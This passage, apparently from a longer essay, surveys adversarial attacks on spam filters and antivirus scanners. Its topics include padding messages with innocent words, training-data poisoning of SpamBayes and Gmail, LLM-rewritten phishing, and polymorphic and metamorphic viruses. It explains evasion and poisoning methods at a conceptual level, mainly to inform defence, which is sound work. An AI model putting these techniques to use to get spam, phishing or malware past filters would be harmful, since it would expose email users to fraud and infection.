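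The table probably understates the value of feedback, because a spammer without it would not know which text collection to use. The 112 words that beat naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles, but beating the maximum entropy filter took 735 words from the same articles. The 149 words that beat maximum entropy came from discussions on Usenet, an early network of online forums, but beating naive Bayes took 257 words from that collection. A spammer who wanted one list for both filters would have done best with spoken English, which took 159 words against naive Bayes and 256 against maximum entropy.

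The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was much easier to defeat for a spammer who could test messages against it. It gave some words very large weights, which improved its accuracy on ordinary mail but also gave spammers more effective words to find. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to keep the weights smaller, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. A filter's accuracy on past mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist someone who can test it.

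Another experiment padded each spam message with up to 100 words from lists of 1,000 innocent words found by testing. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam when the lists held any innocent words and 87% less when they held only the most innocent. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less in both cases. Real filters may do worse, since both filters were more vulnerable in a brief trial with a 5% false positive rate. A filter that must rarely block legitimate mail needs a higher threshold, so spam needs less padding to get through.

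Whether spammers gain enough from the feedback that test messages provide depends on how many people share the filter. Lowd and Meek think it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. This favours Graham's personal filters and helps explain why spammers adapted so quickly to a service as large as Hotmail.

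A provider that lets anyone open an account can hardly stop spammers from seeing which test messages its filter blocks. Lowd and Meek considered giving random wrong answers, but a spammer can repeat each test and average out the errors, which also harm legitimate users. Searching for lists of unrelated words would not work for long either, since spammers can put the words into plausible sentences. Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective, because it takes away the value of words that spammers overuse.

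### A filter that anticipates the disguise

Retraining responds to padding after it has appeared. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to build a filter that predicts how spammers will alter their messages. They treated filtering as a game in which each side has payoffs. The table gives the values from their spam experiments for the version in which the spammer can only add words.

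| Outcome | Filter's payoff | Evader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks spam | +1 | 0 |
| Filter delivers spam | −1 | +20, minus 1 for each added word |
| Filter delivers legitimate mail | +1 | 0 |
| Filter blocks legitimate mail | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The general model also penalizes the filter for each feature it measures. This penalty is negligible for email but could be large in other settings. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of counter-terrorism, where gathering one more piece of evidence may take many staff and intrude on people's privacy.

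The game starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter trained on mail that nobody has disguised. The evader knows this filter completely and looks for the cheapest disguise for each blocked message. If each possible change i has a cost and lowers the score by some amount, the problem is to

minimize Σ cost(i), subject to Σ reduction(i) ≥ the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold

When every added word carries the same penalty for the evader, the best strategy is to add the most innocent words first. In the example of the message that scores +3.0, adding seven words worth −0.5 each brings a penalty of 7 units and a gain of 20, so the evader adds them. If the only words available are worth −0.1, the penalty rises to 31 units, which exceeds the gain, so the evader sends the message unchanged or not at all.

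The filter then takes its turn. For each incoming message, it considers every spam message that the evader would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

P_after(message | spam) = Σ P(original | spam), over all originals whose cheapest disguise is this message

The new filter replaces the ordinary probability that a spammer would send a given message with the sum of the probabilities of all the originals the spammer would have disguised as that message. The sum also includes the message itself as an original if the ordinary filter would have let it through or if disguising it would not be worthwhile.

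For example, the padded message scores −0.5 and contains seven words worth −0.5 each. Naive Bayes would deliver it, but would block it if any one of the seven words were missing, because the score would then be 0. A spammer who adds no more words than necessary always produces a message with this property. The new filter therefore counts the possible originals, including the one that scored +3.0, and rates the message as much more likely to be spam than its own score suggests. To save time, the experiments counted only originals that differed from the received message in one feature.

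Dalvi and colleagues tested this on two collections, one of which was Ling-Spam, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The evader could add words that each counted equally, add words counted by the letter (up to 200 letters), or replace words with synonyms. The table shows the results for the lowest false positive penalty.

| Evader's method | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Naive Bayes: false positives | Anticipating filter: spam missed | Anticipating filter: false positives |
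|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Adding words, priced per word | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adding words, priced per letter | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

By adding up to 20 words per message, the evader got all the spam past naive Bayes. The filter designed to anticipate this evasion missed 93 spam messages, about as many as naive Bayes had missed when the spam was unaltered. Higher penalties for false positives raised the number of missed messages, but the pattern stayed the same.

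Both the attack and the defence probably looked stronger on Ling-Spam than they would elsewhere. Ling-Spam, introduced in *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, is the collection of linguists' mail described earlier, so words from linguistics are very strong signs of legitimate mail in it. That may be why 20 words could disguise all the spam there, while Lowd and Meek's best list needed 29 words to get half of Hotmail's blocked spam past naive Bayes.

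### What the evader knows

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that an evader knows the filter perfectly, because real evaders have to learn about it from guesses, observation and experiments. They therefore asked how close an evader could come to the disguise that changes the spam least, given only one spam message, one legitimate message and the ability to send test messages.

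Lowd and Meek proved that, for filters that add up word weights, such an evader can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of words the filter uses. In trials on the Hotmail filters, more than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum, and even the worst was only 50% above it. The median disguise changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. Finding one took a median of 261,000 tests for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, though limiting the search to 1,000 common words reduced these to 25,000 and 10,000. The procedure failed to start in 16% of the naive Bayes trials and 28% of the maximum entropy trials, but Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around this by starting from different messages.

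Their objection is right that an evader doesn't start out knowing everything about the filter. But their own results suggest that someone with an account and enough patience can eventually do nearly as well as the all-knowing evader in the model. The assumption of full knowledge is much less accurate for a filter that gives no feedback.

Overestimating the evader can make this filter deliver obvious spam. The filter is built on the assumption that spammers disguise every message they easily can. If a message looks like obvious spam and would have been easy to disguise, the formula gives a probability of zero that a spammer sent it, and the filter delivers it. Dalvi and colleagues noted that this helps some legitimate messages that naive Bayes had blocked get through, but it also lets through undisguised spam from a careless sender. Naive Bayes caught 387 of the 481 Ling-Spam messages when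 nobody disguised them, and 20 words or fewer were enough to disguise each of the 387. According to the formula, the anticipating filter would have delivered all 387 in their original form. The published results for the three scenarios do not show this because they cover only disguised mail.

Assuming a single evader is also a serious simplification, because Guerra and colleagues found that some spammers kept using old methods for years after others had moved on. A filter's operator could allow for this by assuming that only some senders disguise their messages, but would then have to estimate how many.

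The payoffs are uncertain too. Dalvi and colleagues chose the payoff of 20 themselves, and expected that in practice each side could roughly guess the other's payoffs. If the true value to a spammer is 40, the 31-word disguise becomes worthwhile, but the filter does not check for it because it was designed for a spammer who gives up at 20. Spammers also sell different products at different margins, so no single figure would be right for all of them.

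### When the evader anticipates the filter

An evader who knows about the anticipating filter can often beat it by disguising the message slightly more than necessary. In the example, the spammer adds an eighth word worth −0.5, which brings the score to −1.0. Removing any one added word still leaves the score below the threshold, so the message no longer looks like one with the fewest added words needed to pass. The filter therefore falls back on the ordinary score and delivers it. The filter's designers could look for disguises with one spare word, but the spammer could then add two spare words.

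Game theory could in principle end this regress with a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues state that an equilibrium always exists if every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. But calculating it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and for more general costs there are far too many strategies to search. With only five words, each present or absent, there are 32 possible messages and more than four billion ways to divide them into spam and legitimate mail.

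They therefore simulated repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer built a new naive Bayes model from the filter's latest decisions and padded messages to beat that model, and the filter anticipated the padding. The anticipating filter did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its payoff kept alternating between two values. Once spammers used a set of innocent words heavily, those words became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words then became innocent again, and the spammers went back to them.

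In this simulation the spammer always treated the filter as ordinary naive Bayes, so it never tried the eighth word. Dalvi and colleagues left open the case of a spammer who plans for a filter that anticipates its attacks. The alternation resembles the rotation through old techniques that Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman thought possible at Hotmail.

In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, the filter author Jonathan Zdziarski (2008) recalled that most people in the field had expected Bayesian filters to fight spam for them. Instead, he wrote, machine learning had turned into "a cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors".

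### Rewriting the message

Padding a message leaves its suspicious words in place. Graham wrote in 2003 that the only strategy likely to succeed for spammers was to rewrite their messages in less spam-like language. He doubted that many would do it, because software could insert random words for them but could not rewrite a sales pitch. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. Dalvi and colleagues' filter, which was designed to anticipate disguises, also did worst against synonyms. It missed 34% of the spam when the evader used them, compared with 19% when the evader added words.

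Language models have since made rewriting easy. The clearest measurements concern phishing, in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or money. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested filters on phishing emails that language models had rephrased. Across its sets of emails, the accuracy of Gmail's filter fell from 96.8% to 88.0%, and SpamAssassin's fell from 95.8% to 86.5%. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing emails written by language models share more words with legitimate mail than older phishing does, which suggests why word-based filters have trouble with them.

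*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) predicts that detection, too, will rely increasingly on language models. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 did better than either conventional filter, but its accuracy also fell, from 98.25% to 93%. Its error rate rose fourfold, about the same increase as for Gmail's filter.

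## Continuous retraining at large email providers, and attempts to corrupt it

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective against padded messages was frequent retraining, which requires a steady supply of newly labelled mail. Large providers get these labels from their users. Gmail users, for example, can click "Report Spam" on spam in the inbox and "Not Spam" on legitimate messages in the spam folder. These reports help the filter keep up with new spam campaigns, but they also let spammers supply some of the labels.

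### How Gmail learns from its users

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google, describes the company's spam filtering system around 2007. User reports fed two parts of the system. One kept running counts of spam and legitimate mail from each sender, and the other inferred new classification rules from very large sets of training messages. Google also used hand-written rules and a method that grouped similar messages.

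The engineers saw that spammers' general methods changed slowly, but that in a concentrated campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, the source and content of the messages could change every hour. A filter therefore had to adapt quickly and from few examples.

User reports are a biased sample, because users report only the filter's mistakes and many never report anything. Suppose a new campaign reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 recipients report it. If the provider treats every unreported message in an inbox as legitimate, its training data will hold 700 copies labelled legitimate and 300 labelled spam, and the filter will learn that the campaign is probably harmless. The bias is worse for the spam folder, because many users rarely check it for legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues chose training messages by rules of thumb and also used semi-supervised learning, which combines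 a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

Sorting each user's spam folder by score would have made false positives easier to find and could have given Google more labels. But spammers regularly tested whether their messages arrived, and the order would have shown them how close each message came to passing the filter.

Redesigning a classifier takes longer than retraining it. Google spent about a year testing RETVec, a component that converts text into numbers for a classifier and is designed to handle misspellings and look-alike characters (Google, 2023). In Gmail's spam filter, RETVec raised the detection rate by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of Google's specialized AI chips by 83%.

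The 38% figure can't apply to Gmail's filtering as a whole. If it is a relative increase in the share of spam caught, the old classifier caught at most 72% in Google's comparison. But SiliconANGLE (2023) reported Google's claim that Gmail's defences stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Either other parts of the system caught most of what this classifier missed, or Google made the comparison on unusually difficult mail. Even at 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages a day would still get through.

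### Judging the sender

A filter can avoid much of the contest over wording by judging who sent a message. This works only if senders cannot easily impersonate each other, and email originally had no way to verify the sender. Two authentication systems, SPF and DKIM, added ways to do so. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of the computers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending system adds a digital signature, which the recipient's provider checks against a key published for the domain.

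Taylor's *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) had already described how Gmail authenticated the domain that sent a message, then checked that domain's record of spam and legitimate mail. By 2007, Gmail immediately labelled mail from senders with very low reputations as spam. In *Gmail's spam filtering*, a reader's summary posted to a Linux users' mailing list, Metro (2007) pointed out that this method, unlike most filters, did not rely on IP addresses. A spammer can get a new IP address by hijacking a home computer, but that does not let the spammer sign mail for a respected company's domain.

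Spammers can change the wording of a message for almost nothing. In a field experiment with 7,741 participants reported by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, software looked up each recipient online and wrote a personal phishing email for about $0.03. A sender's identity is harder to replace. When recipients report enough mail from a domain, its reputation falls for all its messages, and rewording them does not restore it. A new domain has no record of good behaviour, so the spammer must build one up or take over a domain that already has one. Payment processing can be even harder to replace, because a spammer who sells pills by card needs a bank or payment company willing to process the sales, and there are far fewer of those than ways to word an email.

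Still, spammers can buy or borrow identities. Taylor and colleagues found them moving to reputable free email services, whose outgoing mail passes authentication. The spammers used programs to open thousands of accounts, and they paid or tricked people into solving the puzzles meant to stop this. Bursztein, a Google researcher, names the widespread limits on activity per account and per IP address as a major reason for the black market in accounts and IP addresses in his overview *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). These limits make evasion more expensive, though perhaps not by much, given how cheaply spammers could rent hijacked computers.

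Authentication also helps only if legitimate senders adopt it, which has taken years. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, its 2023 announcement of stricter rules, says that an earlier requirement for some form of authentication had reduced unauthenticated mail to Gmail users by 75%. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, since February 2024 anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make unsubscribing easy. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* adds that senders must keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Google phased in enforcement over about two years, whereas a phishing campaign changes hourly. It began with temporary errors on a small part of the offending mail, started gradual rejections in April 2024 and tightened enforcement again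 in November 2025.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Google saw a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages and 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. Valimail sells authentication services, but the more important limitation is that these figures do not measure spam, since spammers can authenticate domains they own. The rules make it easier to hold each domain responsible for its mail, but Google has not published how much spam they prevented.

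### Poisoning SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley tested how much damage an attacker could do to SpamBayes by poisoning its training data. They imagined an organization that retrains one filter periodically, for example every week, on all its users' mail. They let the attacker write the body of some messages but not choose the headers, and they assumed the organization would correctly label all the attack messages as spam.

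The attacker wanted the filter to block legitimate mail. Users who keep losing real messages may turn the filter off, and then they see all the spam. A company might also use such an attack to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid.

In what the researchers called a dictionary attack, each attack message contains a huge list of ordinary words. Leaving out a small adjustment for rare words, SpamBayes scores a word as

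score = (share of spam containing it) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 5 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones has a score of 0.1% / (0.1% + 0.4%), or 0.2, which suggests legitimate mail. If 101 attack messages containing the word are added to the spam, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.1%, and its score rises to 0.84. If the attack messages also contain a common word that had occurred in 1,000 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, that word's score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly through less common words, which include many of the names and technical terms that Graham had relied on to identify his own mail.

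The experiments used mail from a public collection based on the Enron emails. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail after 101 attack messages, built from a list of 90,000 words from Usenet, were added to 10,000 others. The attack messages made up about 1% of the training set. Messages built from a standard English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

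The attack was less subtle than the figure of 1% makes it sound. Nelson and colleagues note that at 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. At 1% it would have contained about three times as many, so a simple limit on message length would probably have exposed this version. The researchers expected attackers to adapt to such checks but did not test this.

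They also tried to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam that contained words likely to appear in it. They added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000 and repeated the test for 20 target messages. An attacker who guessed only 30% of a target's words changed its classification 60% of the time, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Twenty targets is a small sample. These attacks need far fewer words than the dictionary attack, which makes them harder to notice.

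### Defences that test the training data

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first measures each new message's effect on the filter before allowing it into the training set. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares the two versions on 50 others. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if it does too much harm. On average, every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values rejected every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

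This defence failed against attacks that make the filter misclassify a single targeted message. That message has not arrived yet, so tests on old mail may not reveal the damage.

The second defence sets new thresholds for the filter at each retraining. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher threshold might still separate them. This defence stopped SpamBayes from labelling any legitimate mail as spam during the dictionary attack. However, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set, the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", which would have left users to sort most of it themselves.

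Later researchers looked for ways to depend less on new labels. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, called repeated relearning "a weak solution" because evasion is quick, labelling is expensive, and people can deliberately corrupt labels collected from the public. They proposed a program that alters known spam as an evader might, adds the results to the training data, retrains the classifier, and repeats. The altered messages need no new labels because they started as spam. In their experiments, this method did nearly as well as a much slower one that calculates the best classifier directly, and it tolerated some errors in the model of the evader. It does not help against an evader who corrupts the original data, which their study did not address.

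### False reports at Gmail

Gmail's attackers also used poisoning, but with the opposite aim. Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that Gmail would learn to deliver similar mail. Google recorded at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts are better evidence than the Berkeley experiments that poisoning is a practical concern, because spammers evidently thought it was worth the cost of the accounts. Bursztein does not say how much spam got through as a result, so the attempts may have achieved little.

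Engineers at Kaspersky similarly wrote on Securelist, the company's research site, that they considered poisoning far more dangerous to their own spam model than disguised messages, because outsiders could not interact with the model directly.

Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much of the training data any small group of users or IP addresses can supply, for instance by giving each further report from the same user less weight.
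- Run the newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and check how much their decisions differ.
- Keep a curated collection of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release.

A provider that distrusts reports from small groups of users will also react more slowly to honest reports of a new spam campaign, because only a few users have reported the campaign when it starts.

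Comparing new and old versions works best against sudden changes. Huang and colleagues describe a gradual attack on a program that detected network attacks and retrained every week. The attacker added misleading traffic and increased it by a fixed percentage each week. Increases of 5% or 15% made the program miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took much longer but were harder to notice. A comparison with last week's version might miss such a slow change, but a fixed test collection is more likely to reveal the accumulated damage. The collection still needs updating as mail changes, and whoever updates it must keep poisoned examples out.

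### How much spam language models write

By 2025, many spammers were using language models to write their messages. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails caught by the security company Barracuda. They estimated that language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in that sample by April 2025, and at least 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

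Nobody can be certain whether a person or a language model wrote a particular email. To measure their detectors' errors, the researchers therefore treated mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human writing, as Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains. Any such message that a detector attributed to a language model counted as a false positive.

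For example, suppose a detector flags 2% of the old spam and 53% of the new. If x is the share of the new spam that language models wrote, and the detector catches all of it, then x + 0.02 × (1 − x) = 0.53, which gives x = 52%. If the detector misses some, the true share is higher. The calculation assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag human writing from 2025 than from 2022. Concept drift could break that assumption, for instance if people have started to write more like chatbots.

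Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) gives much lower figures from Hoxhunt, a company that runs phishing simulations. AI-written phishing made up less than 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt saw for most of 2025, then increased 14-fold late in the year. Phishing differs from bulk spam, so the nearest academic figure is the 14% for business email compromise. Differences in how each group identified machine writing may explain the rest of the gap. I give the academic estimate more weight because its method for measuring false positives is public.

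Most real phishing is still cruder than what language models can produce. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that models wrote from people's social media posts with a sample from a widely used phishing blocklist. Only 8.6% of the targeted phishing in the sample was personalized, versus 75–92% of the model-written emails.

### Whether rewritten spam gets through more often

Columbia Engineering quotes Hao as saying that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and that this makes spam harder to detect. The second claim is plausible, but the study could not test it because it included only emails that Barracuda had caught. A test would also need a sample of delivered spam. For example, if language models wrote 51% of the blocked spam and 70% of the delivered spam, their messages would be getting through at a little over twice the rate of other spam.

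The available evidence comes from laboratory tests, like those in *Next-Generation Phishing*, that show only the effect of wording. A spammer who rewrites a message but sends it from a domain with a bad reputation may gain much less than in these tests.

Signs of machine writing can also help filters identify phishing. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) trained classifiers on 60 features of style, such as the number of commands and first-person pronouns, and the best reached 96% accuracy. Teesside University cautions that the dataset was small and that all the AI-written phishing came from one model. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, describes a criminal kit that rewrites blocked messages and removes signs of machine writing, so these classifiers will probably need frequent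 retraining as well.

Language models do well as detectors in some tests. Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false positives. Running a large model on every message would be expensive for a provider that blocks 15 billion a day, so it may be better to use one only for doubtful cases.

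Attackers seem to reuse the parts of an attack that are hard to replace and change the rest. According to The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204% as firms face a malicious email*, the security company Cofense found that criminals made each attack look new while reusing the same hidden infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that attached files often had unique fingerprints even when they did the same thing, which makes blocklists of known files less useful. Both findings are reasons to filter by sender and infrastructure. Such filters have less evidence to use when a message contains no link or attachment and only asks for a reply, as 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 did. If the message comes from a hijacked account at a real company, it also passes authentication and benefits from that company's good reputation.

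## Polymorphic viruses and the move from signatures to emulation

By 1990, virus writers could make every copy of a virus look different but do the same thing, as phishers have more recently done with attachments. Antivirus companies spent the 1990s looking for something in these viruses that did not change.

### Fixed viruses and byte signatures

Strictly speaking, a virus is a program that attaches copies of itself to other programs. The earliest viruses made identical copies, so byte signatures worked well against them. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) reports that the first scanners searched every program file from beginning to end for each signature on their list.

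Scanning entire files was very slow on the computers of the time. Researchers noticed that most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a file and were shorter than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Later scanners followed a program's first instructions and searched only where they led, because almost all viruses ran before the host program. Both shortcuts relied on habits that virus writers could change, and some later hid the starting point of their viruses.

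### Encrypted viruses

Virus writers responded to signatures by encrypting their code. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine that decrypts it when the program runs. Ször and Ferrie's *Hunting For Metamorphic* describes Cascade as one of the first such viruses for DOS, the main PC operating system before Windows.

For example, suppose the virus treats each byte of its body as a number from 0 to 255 and adds the same key to every byte, starting again at 0 after 255. There are 256 possible keys, so the body has 256 possible appearances, and a signature taken from one of them misses the other 255. But when an infected program runs, the decryption routine subtracts the key, so the same body runs in all 256 cases.

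The virus could not scramble the decryption routine, because the computer had to run it first. The routine was identical in every copy, so researchers took their signatures from it. Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) says this made detection relatively easy. But the routines were short, often with only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a short signature is more likely to appear in a harmless file.

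Longer signatures are much less likely to match by chance. The computer scientist Spinellis points out that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music probably contains any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and about 18 billion starting positions on the disk, so a four-byte signature would match about four times by chance. If the bytes were random, a ten-byte signature would have less than one chance in 60 trillion of matching anywhere on the disk. Real programs share many common sequences, so their risk of a false positive is higher.

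Some companies reduced this risk with a second check called x-raying. If researchers know the virus's unscrambled body, the scanner can subtract it from the suspect bytes. In the example above, an infected file gives the same number for every byte, and that number is the key. In *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*, Skulason shows that subtraction also reveals the pattern when the key rises by 7 with each byte. But more complicated scrambling defeated the method, and Skulason thought only two products had ever used it.

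### Polymorphic viruses and hand-written detectors

In 1990, Mark Washburn wrote a virus called 1260 that varied the decryption routine as well. Viruses that do this are called polymorphic. Many carry a mutation engine, a program that writes a new decryption routine for each copy. The routines all do the same job in different ways, as 3 + 1 and 6 − 2 both make 4. The body stays the same under the encryption, but a scanner that reads the file finds no fixed sequence to match.

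Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* reports that Tequila and Maltese Amoeba caused the first widespread polymorphic infections in 1991. In 1992, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger gave others a ready-made Mutation Engine with instructions. Polymorphic viruses still made up about 5% of the more than 8,000 viruses known in 1996. Symantec counted only 20 in circulation, up from 16 a year earlier, but two polymorphic viruses were among the 20 most common viruses.

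Researchers first wrote a separate detection program for each polymorphic virus. Skulason describes detecting the Mutation Engine by elimination. The scanner assumed every file was infected, traced its instructions one at a time, and cleared the file when it reached an instruction the engine could not have produced. A detection program could take days or months to write, often slowed the scanner, and did not help detect the next virus.

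These programs also tended to produce false positives, because the engines generated so many different routines that some resembled legitimate code. Skulason notes that such mistakes are a serious problem for an antivirus company but a minor one for a virus. Viruses often check whether they have already infected a file, and one that mistakes a clean file for an infected one loses only one potential target among many.

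A scanner that missed a small share of infected files could eventually miss most of them. Ször and Ferrie recall tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some of the files infected by Mutation Engine viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. A user might restore every detected file from a clean backup, only for the virus to infect the restored files with new variants. At a 10% miss rate, the scanner would miss 10% of the files in the first round and 10% of the restored ones in the second, for a total of 19%. After 22 rounds, about 90% of the files would contain a copy that the scanner can't detect.

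Published test scores did not always reveal such gaps. Skulason describes a company that obtained the samples of a polymorphic virus before they were used in a product review. The company apparently added signatures for just those samples and scored 100%. A later examination showed that its scanner detected only 5% of the virus's copies.

### Running the file in a simulated computer

By 1997, several companies had adopted a more general solution, which Nachenberg calls generic decryption. It relies on the fact that a polymorphic virus must unscramble its body before the body can run. The scanner uses an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, as follows:

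1. The scanner loads the suspect file into the simulated computer, where it cannot damage the real one.
2. The emulator carries out the file's instructions from the beginning. In an infected file, these usually lead straight to the decryption routine.
3. At intervals, the scanner searches the parts of simulated memory that the program has changed, since an unscrambled body would appear there.
4. The scanner stops when it finds a known signature or when further emulation no longer seems worthwhile.

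In the example with 256 keys, a single signature now detects every copy, and would do so even if the engine could write billions of different decryption routines. Scanners continued to rely on signatures, which emulation let them apply once the body was visible, so researchers still had to obtain a specimen of each new virus.

Emulation greatly reduced the work needed to update scanners. Nachenberg reports that a researcher could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months, while virus writers often spent weeks or months on a complex mutation engine. False positives also became rarer because scanners could compare the whole virus body instead of a few bytes of its decryption routine. Nachenberg developed Symantec's emulation system and wrote the company's paper, so these claims do not come from an independent source. But Ször and Ferrie, also at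 Symantec, agreed a few years later that most products could handle polymorphic viruses relatively easily, though they added that some scanners had not survived the transition.

The main drawback of emulation was the computing time it took, mostly on clean files. The emulator can stop running an infected file once a signature appears, but in a clean file no signature ever does. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but checking 1,000 programs would then take three and a half days. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but would miss any virus whose decryption routine began with enough instructions that did nothing.

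Symantec describes a scoring system for deciding when to stop. Each file starts with a 10% probability of infection, and emulation continues as long as the figure stays above zero. The rules adjust it in percentage points:

| What the emulator observes | Change |
|---|---|
| The program discards a stored value without using it | +1.2 |
| An instruction that does nothing | +0.5 |
| No writing to memory within 100 instructions | −5 |
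| A request to DOS | −15 |

A program that makes a request to DOS at the start drops to −5%, and the emulator moves on to the next file. This saves time on ordinary programs, but a virus that makes the same kind of request could escape further examination. Skulason reports that some virus writers had begun to include requests such as asking DOS for its version number to make their code look normal.

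These rules also needed constant maintenance. In Symantec's example, rules tuned to detect 500 viruses might miss 10 of them after a change to catch 5 new ones, so each change required extensive retesting. The company's Striker system instead used a separate profile for each virus or engine and stopped emulating once a file's behaviour fitted none of them. Researchers could add a profile without affecting the others, then distribute it in a monthly update online or on floppy disk. The paper was promoting Striker, but separate profiles do avoid this maintenance problem.

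An emulator also has to imitate a real computer closely enough for the virus to run. Nachenberg warned that some viruses might work only on certain processors. Running every file on 20 simulated processors would have made a scanner too slow to use. Ször and Ferrie later described viruses that copied themselves only on certain days, and one, Magistr, that needed an active internet connection. An emulator that ran a virus on one of its inactive days might find nothing suspicious.

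Some scanners instead ran suspect code one step at a time on the real processor. Skulason considered this dangerous because the scan itself could infect the computer if a virus escaped the scanner's control. Something very similar had already happened once.

### Viruses that rewrite their whole body

A metamorphic virus rewrites its entire body with each copy. It needs no decryption routine, and running it does not reveal a fixed body. When Skulason wrote in the 1990s, viruses that replaced their own instructions with equivalent ones were still only theoretical. In December 1998, a virus writer called Vecna created Regswap, which kept the same instructions but changed which processor registers they used. Signatures with gaps for the changing parts could still detect it. More complex metamorphic viruses followed in 2000, including Zperm and Evol.

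The number of forms a virus can take is a poor measure of how hard the virus is to detect. The table compares the 256-key example with four viruses that Ször and Ferrie describe.

| Virus | What varies | Possible forms | What a scanner can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with one-byte keys | The key | 256 | The decryption routine |
| Memorial | The decryption routine | 96 patterns | The body, once unscrambled |
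| BadBoy | The order of 8 sections | 40,320 | The sections |
| Ghost | The order of 10 sections | 3,628,800 | The sections |
| Zperm | Inserted jumps and equivalent instructions | At least n! for n core instructions | No fixed sequence, even in memory |

Ghost had almost 38,000 times as many forms as Memorial had decryption patterns, but ordinary signatures could detect it because each section of its code stayed intact. Some products missed copies of Memorial, which changed its decryption routine so rarely that researchers could easily overlook some variants.

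Researchers looked for side effects of infection when viruses rewrote their code more thoroughly. Zmist, for example, could make one part of an infected file at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. A scanner could check this quickly, but compressed programs that unpack themselves often show the same difference. Ször and Ferrie write that combining this sign with others reduces the risk of false positives but never eliminates it.

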